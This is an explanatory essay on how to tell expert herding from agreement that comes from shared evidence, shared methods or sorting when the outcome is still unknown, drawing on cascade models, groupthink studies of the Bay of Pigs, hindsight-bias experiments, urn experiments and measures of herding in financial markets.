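# Telling herding from a shared response to common evidence before the outcome is known

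## What herding is, and why agreement alone does not show it

Herding means moving one's stated view towards the views of others instead of reporting what one's own evidence supports. Economists and psychologists study it in investors, forecasters, juries and committees, because people normally treat agreement as evidence. Most of us take a conclusion more seriously when twenty specialists reach it than when one does. Herding weakens that evidence, because twenty people who follow one another supply fewer than twenty independent opinions.

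People can agree on something false without copying each other, so a failed consensus does not prove that experts herded. Critics usually accuse experts of herding only after a consensus fails, often influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. For some questions, such as how much risk advanced AI poses, the outcome is not yet known. To judge whether experts are herding on these questions, an observer needs an outcome-blind test, one that does not depend on whether the consensus proved right.

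### Ways to agree without copying

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, define an investor as herding if she would have made an investment without knowing what other investors had decided, but drops it on finding that they stayed out. She also herds if she would not have invested on her own but does so on finding that others did. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can observe the decision she would have made alone.

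Suppose interest rates jump and many investors sell shares in the same week. This can look like herding, but each investor may have reacted to the same public news and would have sold without knowing what the others did. Bikhchandani and Sharma call such cases "spurious herding". The news here is an example of common evidence, which is information that several people hold at once and that can lead each of them to the same view without imitation. The economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, writing on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, complain that earlier empirical researchers looked for clusters of trades and treated any they found as herding.

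Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors, like the members of many expert panels, all rely on the same body of evidence rather than each having a separate source. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead the whole panel at once.

A shared method is a procedure that many people use and that gives them similar results, including similar errors, without any copying. Twenty laboratories that calibrate their scales against the same faulty reference weight will report the same wrong mass, even if none of them sees another's figures.

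Agreement can also arise through sorting, when people who already hold a view join a group or those who doubt it leave. Researchers on social networks study a closely related tendency, homophily, in which similar people form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two friends, Pat and Lee, whose weight changes at about the same time. Both students had recently been injured, and the injuries explain both the friendship and the weight changes, but an observer could wrongly conclude that one student influenced the other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that this problem is general. A researcher who only observes a network cannot separate influence from homophily without strong assumptions about the social process or about how completely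 the data cover people's relevant traits. The same problem arises with a school of thought, whose members may have persuaded one another or may all have held the view before they joined.

### Two reasons to follow the others

True herding also takes more than one form. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their private signals (evidence that only they have seen), so later agreement adds no information. In reputational herding, people stay close to the majority because being wrong alone damages their reputation more than being wrong with others.

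The reputational account of herding goes back to *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990). In its model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Neither knows whether she is good at her job. Good managers all receive the same informative signal, while bad managers receive noise. If the second manager contradicts the first and turns out wrong, her employer will suspect that she is a bad manager. If both are wrong, the employer can blame bad luck, since a misleading signal would have fooled every good manager. The second manager therefore copies the first, whatever her own signal was.

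Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result required good managers to make correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, traced the requirement to one special assumption in the model and showed that, without that assumption, reputational herding arises even when the managers' signals are independent. They also showed that neither form of herding implies the other. In one of their cases, the second manager invests to protect her reputation even though, given all her evidence, the project will lose money on average, which nobody in a cascade would do.

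This difference matters to anyone looking for dissent. Someone who herds for the sake of her reputation might tell a friend the opposite of what she tells the committee, while someone in a cascade defends the consensus sincerely, even in private, because other people's choices have persuaded her.

### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of an academic paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper leans towards rejection, because he cannot judge its quality perfectly and the earlier rejection is evidence of it. A third referee who knows of two rejections leans further towards rejection.

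In their basic model, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something, such as a new treatment. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person receives one private signal, which in this example is right two times in three, independently of the others. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. Anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

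Suppose that adopting is the right choice. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

1. Ann goes first. She has only her signal, so she follows it, and adopts with probability 2/3.
2. Bob can read Ann's signal off her choice. If his own signal matches hers, he does as she did. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.
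3. Carol sees two choices. If they differ, she can infer that the signals behind them cancelled, and she is back in Ann's position. If both adopted, she adopts too, even when her own signal is against it.

In the last case, Carol considers how likely Ann and Bob were to both adopt. If adopting is right, the probability is 5/9, because either both get favourable signals (4/9), or Ann gets a favourable one, Bob does not, and his coin comes up for adoption (1/9). If adopting is wrong, the probability is 2/9. Two adoptions therefore favour adopting by 5 to 2. A contrary signal would halve those odds to 5 to 4, still in favour of adopting, so Carol adopts whatever her signal is. Dan, who comes next, knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did, as does everyone after him.

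After two people, then, a correct cascade has begun with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the process starts afresh with the next pair. Those undecided runs die out quickly (after ten people, only about one sequence in 1,800 is still without a cascade), and the correct and wrong cascades share the total in the ratio 5 to 2. The cascade that finally forms is wrong with probability 2/7, about 29%. For signals that are right with probability *p*, the general expression is

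(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

A person with one signal and nobody to watch would be wrong 33% of the time. The thousandth person in the queue, who can see the choices of all 999 predecessors, improves on that by less than five percentage points. If people could see one another's signals instead of only their choices, a long enough queue would almost surely settle on the right answer. But after the first few people, nobody's signal reaches anyone else.

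The order in which the signals happen to arrive also matters a lot. If the first four are favourable, favourable, unfavourable and unfavourable, everybody adopts. If the same four signals arrive in reverse order, everybody rejects.

### What a wrong consensus tells an observer

We can compare three groups of 21 people. The first group decides in sequence, as above. In the second, all 21 people read a single shared signal, which is right two times in three. In the third, each person has an independent signal, also right two times in three, and acts on it without seeing the others. The third group's consensus is the majority's choice.

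| How the group came to its view | Chance that the consensus is wrong | Private signals against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 2/7, about 29% | From the third person of a quick cascade on: about a third if the consensus is right, two thirds if it is wrong |
| One shared signal | 1/3, about 33% | None |
| Majority of 21 independent signals | About 5.6% | About seven of the 21, and their choices show it |

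Suppose an observer considers herding and independent evidence equally likely, and then learns that the consensus was wrong. A wrong consensus is about five times as likely in a cascade (29%) as under independent evidence (5.6%), so her probability of herding rises from 50% to about 84%. Critics make this inference after a failure, and it is sound if independent evidence is the only alternative to herding.

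When the alternative to herding is that everyone relied on the same piece of evidence, a group's failure is slight evidence against herding. A cascade is wrong slightly less often than a group that relied on one piece of evidence, because Carol and those after her have the choices of at least two people to go on. Failure therefore multiplies the odds of herding by 6/7, so an observer who thought the two explanations equally likely should lower her probability of herding from 50% to about 46%. Critics who treat the failure as proof of herding have usually compared herding only with independent judgment, not with a shared response to common evidence.

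These numbers are specific to this model and change considerably with its assumptions. If signals are right only 55% of the time, the cascade is wrong 43% of the time and the independent majority 32%, so the factor of five shrinks to about 1.35. The factor grows without limit as the group gets larger, because the independent majority's error falls towards zero (Condorcet's jury theorem) while the cascade's error stays at 2/7. If the shared signal had been right nine times in ten, a wrong consensus would favour herding after all, by a factor of nearly three. A critic therefore cannot infer anything from the failure without knowing how good the common evidence was at the time, which is often the point in dispute.

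### Looking behind the agreement

The last column of the table is more useful than the middle one. Some people in a cascade hold private signals against the consensus, whereas nobody does when the whole group shares one signal. If Carol starts a cascade in a group of 21, nineteen people act regardless of their own evidence, and the chance that none of them has a contrary signal is at most about one in 2,200. An observer who could ask each of them what their own evidence showed could therefore tell the two explanations apart almost perfectly, without knowing whether the consensus was right.

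The observer would have to word the question carefully. Carol, despite her contrary signal, still puts the probability that adopting is the better choice at 5/9, so she will honestly answer yes if asked whether she agrees with the consensus. It is more useful to ask what she would have concluded before she saw the others' choices. Failing that, the observer can ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. In the same cascade, people with contrary signals would give about 56% and people with favourable ones about 83%, a difference that the all-or-nothing choice hides. Bikhchandani and his co-authors note in the 2021 review that cascades generally do not arise when people can adjust their actions by small degrees, since each action then reveals something about the signal behind it.

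In real groups, people may all have the same documents and still differ over how far to trust them. Bikhchandani and Sharma treat such an assessment as private information, so a group can contain contrary readings of common evidence even when nobody copies anybody. The sign of a cascade is that everyone makes the same public choice even though some people hold private evidence against it. When people judge independently, those with contrary signals act on them and the group visibly splits.

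Complete agreement is therefore suspicious in itself. Twenty-one independent signals, each right two times in three, all point the same way only about once in 5,000 trials. Suppose an observer allows a 1% chance that the 21 people all relied on one source, and otherwise takes them to be independent. If they split fourteen to seven, she can rule out the single source and be 99% confident in the majority. If they are unanimous, the single source becomes by far the most likely explanation, and her confidence in their conclusion should be only about 67%. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the numerical tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Unanimity of this kind shows that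 the judgments depend on something in common, but not whether that is imitation, one piece of evidence or one faulty method.

A sudden collapse of the consensus does not settle whether a group was herding either, because both kinds of group can reverse themselves very quickly. Bikhchandani and his co-authors stress that cascades are fragile: a little public news can break one because it rests on so little information. In the running example, one public signal against the consensus cuts the odds from 5 to 2 down to 5 to 4, and the next person with a contrary signal of her own will then go against the consensus. The same news takes a group that relied on one shared signal from 2 to 1 down to even odds.

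### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named the general difficulty "the reflection problem". In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a working paper published in a journal two years later, Manski (1991) asked what a researcher can learn about social influence from data on behaviour alone. Manski (2006) explains the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. An observer sees a person and the person's image in a mirror move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person to move, the person might cause the image to move, or both might respond to something else. The observer cannot tell which by recording more movements, because she needs some knowledge of optics to do so.

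Members of a group tend to behave alike. This may be because they respond to what the others do, or because they face similar circumstances or were similar to begin with. Manski gives the example of a researcher who has data on pupils' achievement, ability and ethnicity. The data fit an account in which each pupil's achievement mirrors that of pupils with the same ability and ethnicity, and ability has no direct effect. They can equally fit an account in which pupils do not influence one another. Unless the researcher already knows which people each pupil takes as a reference group, they cannot tell which account is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

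Manski took no position on how strong social influence is. He thought the problem explained why many economists could go on regarding social influence as mostly illusory while sociologists continued to regard it as fundamental. Researchers can decide between these views by adding assumptions, but he warned that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

His result covers data on behaviour, and he names controlled experiments and people's own explanations of their behaviour as two other sources of evidence. A study of expert opinion can draw on all three, and it can look for three kinds of sign before an outcome is known. The first is copying, which leaves traces that one person's stated view came from another's, such as a borrowed error or an estimate that shifts after its author has seen other people's. The second is suppressed dissent, which is disagreement that people keep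 private, or that they state but others keep from being heard. The third is excess agreement, which is less spread among a set of judgments than one would expect from independent judges with the same evidence.

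## The Bay of Pigs and other groupthink cases: how a known outcome changes the diagnosis

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had trained them and planned the operation, and President Kennedy had approved it after meetings at which few of his advisers objected. Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days.

The psychologist Irving Janis wondered how such intelligent people could have accepted a plan as poor as the Bay of Pigs invasion. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, he found an answer during a seminar on the psychology of small groups. He suggested that the White House advisers had behaved like the ordinary people he studied, who tended to seek agreement when group solidarity was high. He called this groupthink. The term covers herding and suppressed dissent, but also overconfidence that members may share without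 having copied it from one another.

### Janis's eight symptoms

Janis lists eight symptoms of groupthink in *Group think*. Members of the group share an illusion of invulnerability, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put direct pressure on anyone who objects, keep their own doubts to themselves and believe that everyone else agrees. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the group from unwelcome information. In the Bay of Pigs case, Janis saw the illusion of invulnerability in the false assumption that the United States could keep its part in the invasion secret.

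Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, supplied much of the evidence for self-censorship. He had written to Kennedy to oppose the invasion, but he said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him to stop pressing the point, which Janis counted as mindguarding.

Schlesinger's memoranda are good evidence of suppressed dissent because he wrote them before anyone knew how the invasion would end. His explanation of his silence is weaker evidence because he published it in 1965, after the invasion had failed, when any former adviser had a motive to remember his doubts as clear.

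The memoranda also record only one man's doubts. His colleagues had heard the same CIA briefings, and because the plan was secret, they had few outsiders to consult. Their agreement may have been partly a response to common evidence, which was bad. As in the earlier example of the cascade and the shared signal, the failure itself does little to distinguish herding from a shared response to the evidence.

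### Choosing cases by how they ended

Janis began with four decisions that had ended badly: the Bay of Pigs invasion, the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He also studied two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), describes how Janis worked out the symptoms of groupthink by comparing the failures with the successes. In 1982 Janis added another failure, the Watergate cover-up.

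To find out whether the symptoms cause failure, a researcher needs to know how often groups with the symptoms fail and how often groups without them do. Janis could not learn either rate from cases he had picked for their results. Suppose that three quarters of all White House decisions show the symptoms and that the symptoms have no effect on the outcome. A researcher who studies only fiascoes will still find the symptoms in about three quarters of them, and may easily mistake the symptoms for the cause.

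The two successes do not remove the difficulty. If four of six decisions show the symptoms, and the symptoms are unrelated to success, those four will be exactly the four failures one time in 15. That would be modest evidence for the theory if Janis had fixed his list of symptoms before applying it to six new cases. But he drew up the list from these six, so the list was bound to fit them fairly well.

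Watergate was a better test, because Janis had his theory by then and applied it more systematically, but he added two causes to the theory after studying the case. He also disagreed with the psychologist Bertram Raven about whether Nixon's circle had the cohesion that the theory requires. Raven had examined relations among 12 people and found loyalty to Nixon but little mutual attraction. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were a group of five, who got on during the crucial period. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to test if the researcher can decide who belonged to the group after seeing which choice fits the theory.

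In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, Raven pointed out that Nixon's group came close to succeeding. If the cover-up had held, nobody would have listed the group among the fiascoes, although its members would have deliberated in the same way. The management researcher Ramon Aldag, a long-standing critic of the theory, complains that "flawed decisions are quickly dissected for signs of groupthink". Few people look for the same signs in successful decisions.

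### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Choosing failures as case studies would do less harm if people could ignore the outcome when they read the record of a decision. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) tested whether they can.

His participants, students at two Israeli universities, read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the result. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that stated the result, but each group read a different one, so three of the four were false.

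English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average probability of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who did not know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

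The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who did not know the result rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The rise shrank only from 10.8 to 9.2 points. In a third, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who had read an outcome gave it 8.7 points more, on average, than those who had not. This last task is close to a historian's, who also has to reconstruct what seemed likely to people who could not know what came next.

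Later researchers have found the bias repeatedly, though it is usually modest. A 1991 meta-analysis of more than 120 studies by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham put the average effect at a correlation of about 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures.

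Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seemed. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out, and it can occur even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated it by stating the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one, a physician chose a bypass operation for a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

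Across all the matched pairs of cases, decisions with good outcomes scored 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count, and the seven who answered no still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 participants and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

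In the most striking of the five experiments, 111 students had enough information to judge a classmate's choice without relying on its result. Each imagined that the classmate was betting on their behalf, from either an ordinary pack of cards or a "mystery" pack with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won $20 and a black card won nothing. In one version the classmate tried the mystery pack, drew red and then switched to the ordinary pack. In another she drew black and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery pack holds few red ones. Yet when the classmate had won both bets, 13 students became more willing to let her choose again and one became less willing. When she had lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

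People are sometimes right to take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey point out that an outside judge often lacks information the decision-maker had, in which case a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Presidents and their advisers usually know things that a historian does not, so the failure at the Bay of Pigs does count against them to some extent. The bias is to count the outcome even when the judge has all the information the decision-makers had.

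Some of Janis's symptoms are more exposed to these biases than others. Suppose an adviser hears a warning and gives reasons for setting it aside. A reader of the minutes will tend to think he was explaining the warning away if it proved correct, but will tend to see sound judgment in the same words if it proved a false alarm. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before Pearl Harbor, one of Janis's own cases, and observed that relevant signals are much easier to pick out afterwards. By contrast, a reader can tell that Schlesinger's memoranda opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion without knowing how it turned out.

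### Scoring decisions instead of narrating them

Janis himself helped to gather stronger evidence for the theory. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. They scored each one for seven defects in how the president and his advisers reached their decision, such as a poor search for information. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

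This was a clear advance on Janis's case studies, because the sample included good and bad results and different people judged process and outcome. But the people judging process could still know the outcome. Anyone scoring the missile crisis in the 1980s knew that it had ended without a war, as did the historians whose accounts supplied the details. If those historians looked harder for blunders in crises that went badly, the correlation would appear even if all 19 groups had deliberated equally well.

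Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and argued that new evidence made the accounts behind its score look incomplete. He thought this cast doubt on the study's conclusions and on its criteria for a good decision process. The original team defended its assessment in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Rescoring one case would not overturn a pattern across 19. But if incomplete sources misled researchers about the best documented crisis, the scores for the more obscure ones are unlikely to be more reliable.

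Schafer and Crichlow (2002) extended the approach to 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*. They coded the decision process themselves from case studies and had 21 foreign policy experts score the outcomes. Better process again went with better outcomes in this second set of decisions. But these case studies were also written after the events, so hindsight may have influenced the findings in both sets.

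The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues tried a different method in 1992, which Esser describes in his review. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The rater must decide which features stand out and consider the same features in every case. The team sorted the statements for ten decisions from the point of view of people who had written about them, then compared each pattern with an ideal case of groupthink and an ideal case of vigilant decision-making.

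The results agreed with Janis on all seven of his cases. Tetlock's team also classed the British appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. But they found little sign of groupthink in the 1975 rescue of the American ship *Mayaguez* or the 1980 attempt to free the hostages in Iran, two military missions that Janis had suggested as candidates. They also found no support for group cohesion as a cause, which was central to Janis's theory. Faults in the organisation and its procedures were better predictors.

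By design, the raters adopted the views of authors who knew the outcome, so even a neutral rater would have reproduced any hindsight in the books. The Iranian case suggests that hindsight did not determine everything, since the mission failed disastrously and the accounts still described careful deliberation. In 1984, another researcher, Smith, had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the same decision, though Esser considers that analysis more casual.

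The psychologist Clark McCauley added a case of the opposite kind in 1989. He argued that Kennedy's advisers made two decisions during the missile crisis. They first agreed quickly that a tough military response was necessary, which McCauley considered groupthink. They then debated at length what form it should take and settled on a naval blockade. With these additions, the examples cover all four combinations of process and outcome.

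| | Ended badly | Ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Pearl Harbor, North Korea, Bay of Pigs, Vietnam, Watergate, appeasement | First decision in the missile crisis |
| Careful deliberation | Hostage rescue in Iran | Marshall Plan, blockade of Cuba |

Most of the cases still fall on the diagonal, as the theory predicts. But researchers have mainly studied famous failures, so the cell counts do not show how often groupthink leads to failure.

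### Silent doubters and sincere believers

McCauley also asked whether the members of these groups believed what they said. He distinguished compliance, in which people agree in public but not in private, from internalisation, in which they come to accept the group's view. Of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, he found compliance in two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and internalisation in the other four. Janis had mostly written as if members came to accept the group's view.

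Schlesinger's memoranda are evidence of compliance, because they contain objections he did not press in the meetings. Members who were persuaded have no such gap between their private and public views, so, as with a cascade, an observer would need to know what they thought before they met.

McCauley worked from Janis's accounts of the cases. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford, reconsidered two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. Much of this evidence did not support Janis's description. Kramer concluded that Janis had overestimated the pressures within the group and underestimated political considerations. An adviser may keep quiet because he can see that the president has political reasons to go ahead, even in a group with no solidarity.

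Kramer's sources also need sorting by whether they were produced before or after the outcome was known. An oral history from a participant who has spent years explaining the disaster contains hindsight, whichever account it favours, while a declassified memorandum from March 1961, the month before the invasion, does not.

### What a fair diagnosis would need

A fair diagnosis would start with records made before the outcome was known, such as memoranda, minutes, diaries and recordings. Tetlock moved in this direction in 1979 by analysing public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. He found that leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about the issues and more favourably about their own side, but no more negatively about their opponents. Nobody could revise those statements after the event, but leaders make public statements to win support, so they are an uncertain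 guide to what was said in private. The private record is fuller for the missile crisis, a success, than for the Bay of Pigs, a failure, because Kennedy only installed his secret taping system in the summer of 1962. For the Bay of Pigs, historians depend much more on what people wrote down or remembered.

Researchers also need rules for using the record. In a study of a dispute at Kent State University, Hensley and Griffin (1986) required at least two examples of each symptom, did not count any example towards more than one symptom, and dropped evidence if another source cast doubt on its validity. Rules like these make it harder to find groupthink in every case, but they do not stop knowledge of the outcome from influencing how researchers interpret each example.

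The people who score the record should therefore not know the result. Asking them to ignore it is not enough, since Fischhoff's students could not do so. Raters will already know how the Bay of Pigs ended, but researchers could use obscure decisions, or remove names and dates and cut the record off at the moment of choice. Fischhoff chose unfamiliar events for this reason. Researchers could then check whether any raters had guessed the outcome, and whether those who had gave different scores.

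Finally, each failure should be compared with successes that looked similar beforehand in their stakes, available time and quality of information. Janis's best pair, the Bay of Pigs decision and the missile crisis, comes close because many of the same advisers took part in both. But by 1962 they had lived through the first failure, and they faced a different problem with different intelligence. Researchers could make a stronger comparison by scoring many decisions by similar groups for signs of groupthink before looking up the outcomes, including decisions that were forgotten because nothing went wrong.

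## Urn experiments and stock markets: separating private evidence from imitation

Nobody can know what each of Kennedy's advisers would have concluded alone. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give each participant a piece of private evidence, record it, and see whether the participant acts on it or follows the others. Financial markets offer far more data, but traders do not publish their private evidence, so researchers have to infer copying from trades and forecasts.

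### Drawing balls from an urn

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenter secretly chose one of two urns by rolling a die. Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held two dark and one light. Six participants took turns in random order. Each drew a ball, returned it without showing it to the others, and told the group which urn she thought it came from. Anyone who named the right urn earned two dollars.

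The first two participants are in the same position as Ann and Bob in the earlier example, except that most people whose ball conflicted with the first guess followed their own draw. A third participant who hears A twice can therefore infer two light balls. If her own ball is dark, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of urn A, so she should say A against her own evidence, and a cascade begins.

Anderson and Holt knew that this participant had drawn a dark ball, so they could tell she was following the others. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where the draws allowed one, and some settled on the wrong urn. If everyone reasons correctly, one cascade in five is wrong, because two misleading draws are a quarter as likely as two accurate ones. The earlier example gave a higher rate, 2/7, because Bob tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, which made his choice less informative.

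In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott replicated the experiment and added versions with other rewards, including one that rewarded conformity. Rewarding conformity gives participants a reason to copy others that has nothing to do with evidence, as concern for reputation does outside the laboratory.

Other researchers doubted that participants reason in the way the model assumes. Three people who all draw light balls will all say A whether or not they listen to one another, so only cases in which a participant's ball conflicts with the earlier guesses can show whether the participant is using those guesses. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested experimentally whether people in cascades calculated probabilities correctly. They found little evidence that people did, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

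In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind, which gave him enough data to estimate which action paid better in each situation, given the mistakes earlier participants actually made. When it paid to follow others against their own signal, participants failed to do so in most cases. In an earlier version of the paper, he calculated that they earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

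On average, participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A person who maximised her earnings would do so whenever the signal was more likely to be wrong than right. The third participant in Anderson and Holt's game faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, the average threshold, if the first two have followed their draws. Carol, in the coin-tossing version, faces only 5 to 4, so a typical participant in her place would have followed her own signal and the cascade would not have started.

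Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants what it was. His test can therefore indicate irrationality where there is none. The objection concerns how badly participants did and does not affect Huck and Oechssler's separate finding.

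These experiments suggest that people copy less than the theory predicts when they have evidence of their own and only money at stake. This helps those who choose later, because a person who follows her own signal reveals it to them. But the participants had no careers to protect, and they knew exactly how reliable each signal was. Someone who reads an expert's opinion rarely knows how good the expert's evidence is, and may follow that opinion more or less readily than a participant follows another's guess about an urn.

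Choices alone can also make a cascade look more complete than it is. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, and in one version gave them signals of varying strength. If ten people in a row choose A, the eleventh may ignore her own signal altogether, or she may still choose B if her signal is strong enough. In the second case the agreement can still be corrected, but an observer can distinguish the two cases only by asking what evidence would change her mind.

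### Counting one-sided trades

In markets, researchers began by looking for investors who trade in the same direction. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced the best-known measure in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices* (1992). For each stock in each quarter, they took the fund managers who had traded it and found the share who were net buyers, *p*. They compared this with the average share of buyers across all stocks in that quarter, *p̄*. Independent managers rarely split exactly in line with the average, so they also subtracted the gap that chance alone would produce, *A*:

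*H* = |*p* − *p̄*| − *A*

Suppose half of the managers' trades in a quarter are purchases. Of ten managers who trade one company's shares, eight buy, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.50 is 0.30. Ten independent managers would show an average gap of about 0.12, and subtracting this gives an *H* of about 0.18. Across 769 American funds, Lakonishok and his co-authors found an average *H* of only 0.027. If managers normally split evenly, about 53% of those trading a typical stock were on the same side.

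Suppose the company had just announced excellent results. Eight of the ten managers might have bought without knowing what the others were doing, and *H* would be the same. *H* therefore cannot separate the spurious herding described earlier from what Bikhchandani and Sharma call intentional herding, in which investors deliberately copy one another. Subtracting the quarter's average removes the effect of news that moves all stocks together, such as a rise in interest rates, but not the effect of news about one company. It also removes real copying if managers follow one another into the whole market at once.

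The researchers who developed such measures acknowledged that one-sided trading need not be herding. A low value of *H* is more informative than a high one, because *H* would be unlikely to be near zero if managers copied one another heavily in individual stocks.

### Inferring private information from a day's trades

Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tried to recover the missing private signals by modelling how trades come about. They use a stricter definition of herding, in which a trader herds if she buys despite bad private information after the price has risen, or sells despite good private information after it has fallen.

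On some days in the model, an event before trading starts changes what a company is worth. Some traders then receive a private signal about whether the change is good or bad, though the signal may be wrong. Everyone else trades for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker, the dealer who sets the prices, sees the orders but does not know whether an event has occurred.

Herding is possible here because the market maker doesn't know whether anything has happened to change the shares' value. When several buy orders arrive in a row, he raises the price only a little, because the buyers may simply have money to invest. An informed trader knows that something has happened, so she treats the orders as stronger evidence of good news. Even if her own signal was bad, she may now think the shares are worth more than the asking price, and buy. If the market maker also knew that something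 had happened, the price would keep up with her estimate and she would have no reason to follow the other buyers.

Cipriani and Guarino fitted this model to trades in Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, over the 252 trading days of 1995. Busy days with mostly purchases probably had good news, busy days with mostly sales probably had bad news, and quiet days probably had none. The balance of buying and selling on busy days helps in estimating how many traders were informed and how often their signals were wrong. Cipriani and Guarino chose the values that made the observed sequences of buying, selling and inactivity most probable. They estimated that there was news on 28% of days, that 42% of traders on those days were informed, and that 39% of the informed traders' signals were wrong.

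From these values they calculated how favourable a signal an informed trader needed to buy at each moment. If a mildly bad signal was enough, some traders would herd. They found at least a little herd-buying in 30% of trading periods and herd-selling in 37%, but usually only traders with very weak signals would have herded. On days with news, an average of 2% of the informed traders with bad signals would have bought, and 4% of those with good signals would have sold. On a few days these proportions were much higher, reaching 11% for buying and 29% for selling.

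This is close to an outcome-blind test, because Cipriani and Guarino used only the sequence of trades and did not need to know whether the crowd was right. Without the outcome, the test relies heavily on the model.

The most important assumption for telling herding from common evidence is that the traders' signals are independent given the true value. Suppose twenty informed traders all read the same mistaken research note and sold their shares one after another. None of them would have copied anyone, but the model does not allow for shared errors, so it would have to treat their orders as separate bad signals or as herding.

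Public announcements are less of a problem in theory. Cipriani and Guarino assume that an announcement changes the traders' and the market maker's estimates by the same amount, so it moves the price without giving anybody a reason to trade. In practice, investors often disagree about what an announcement means, and then they do trade on it.

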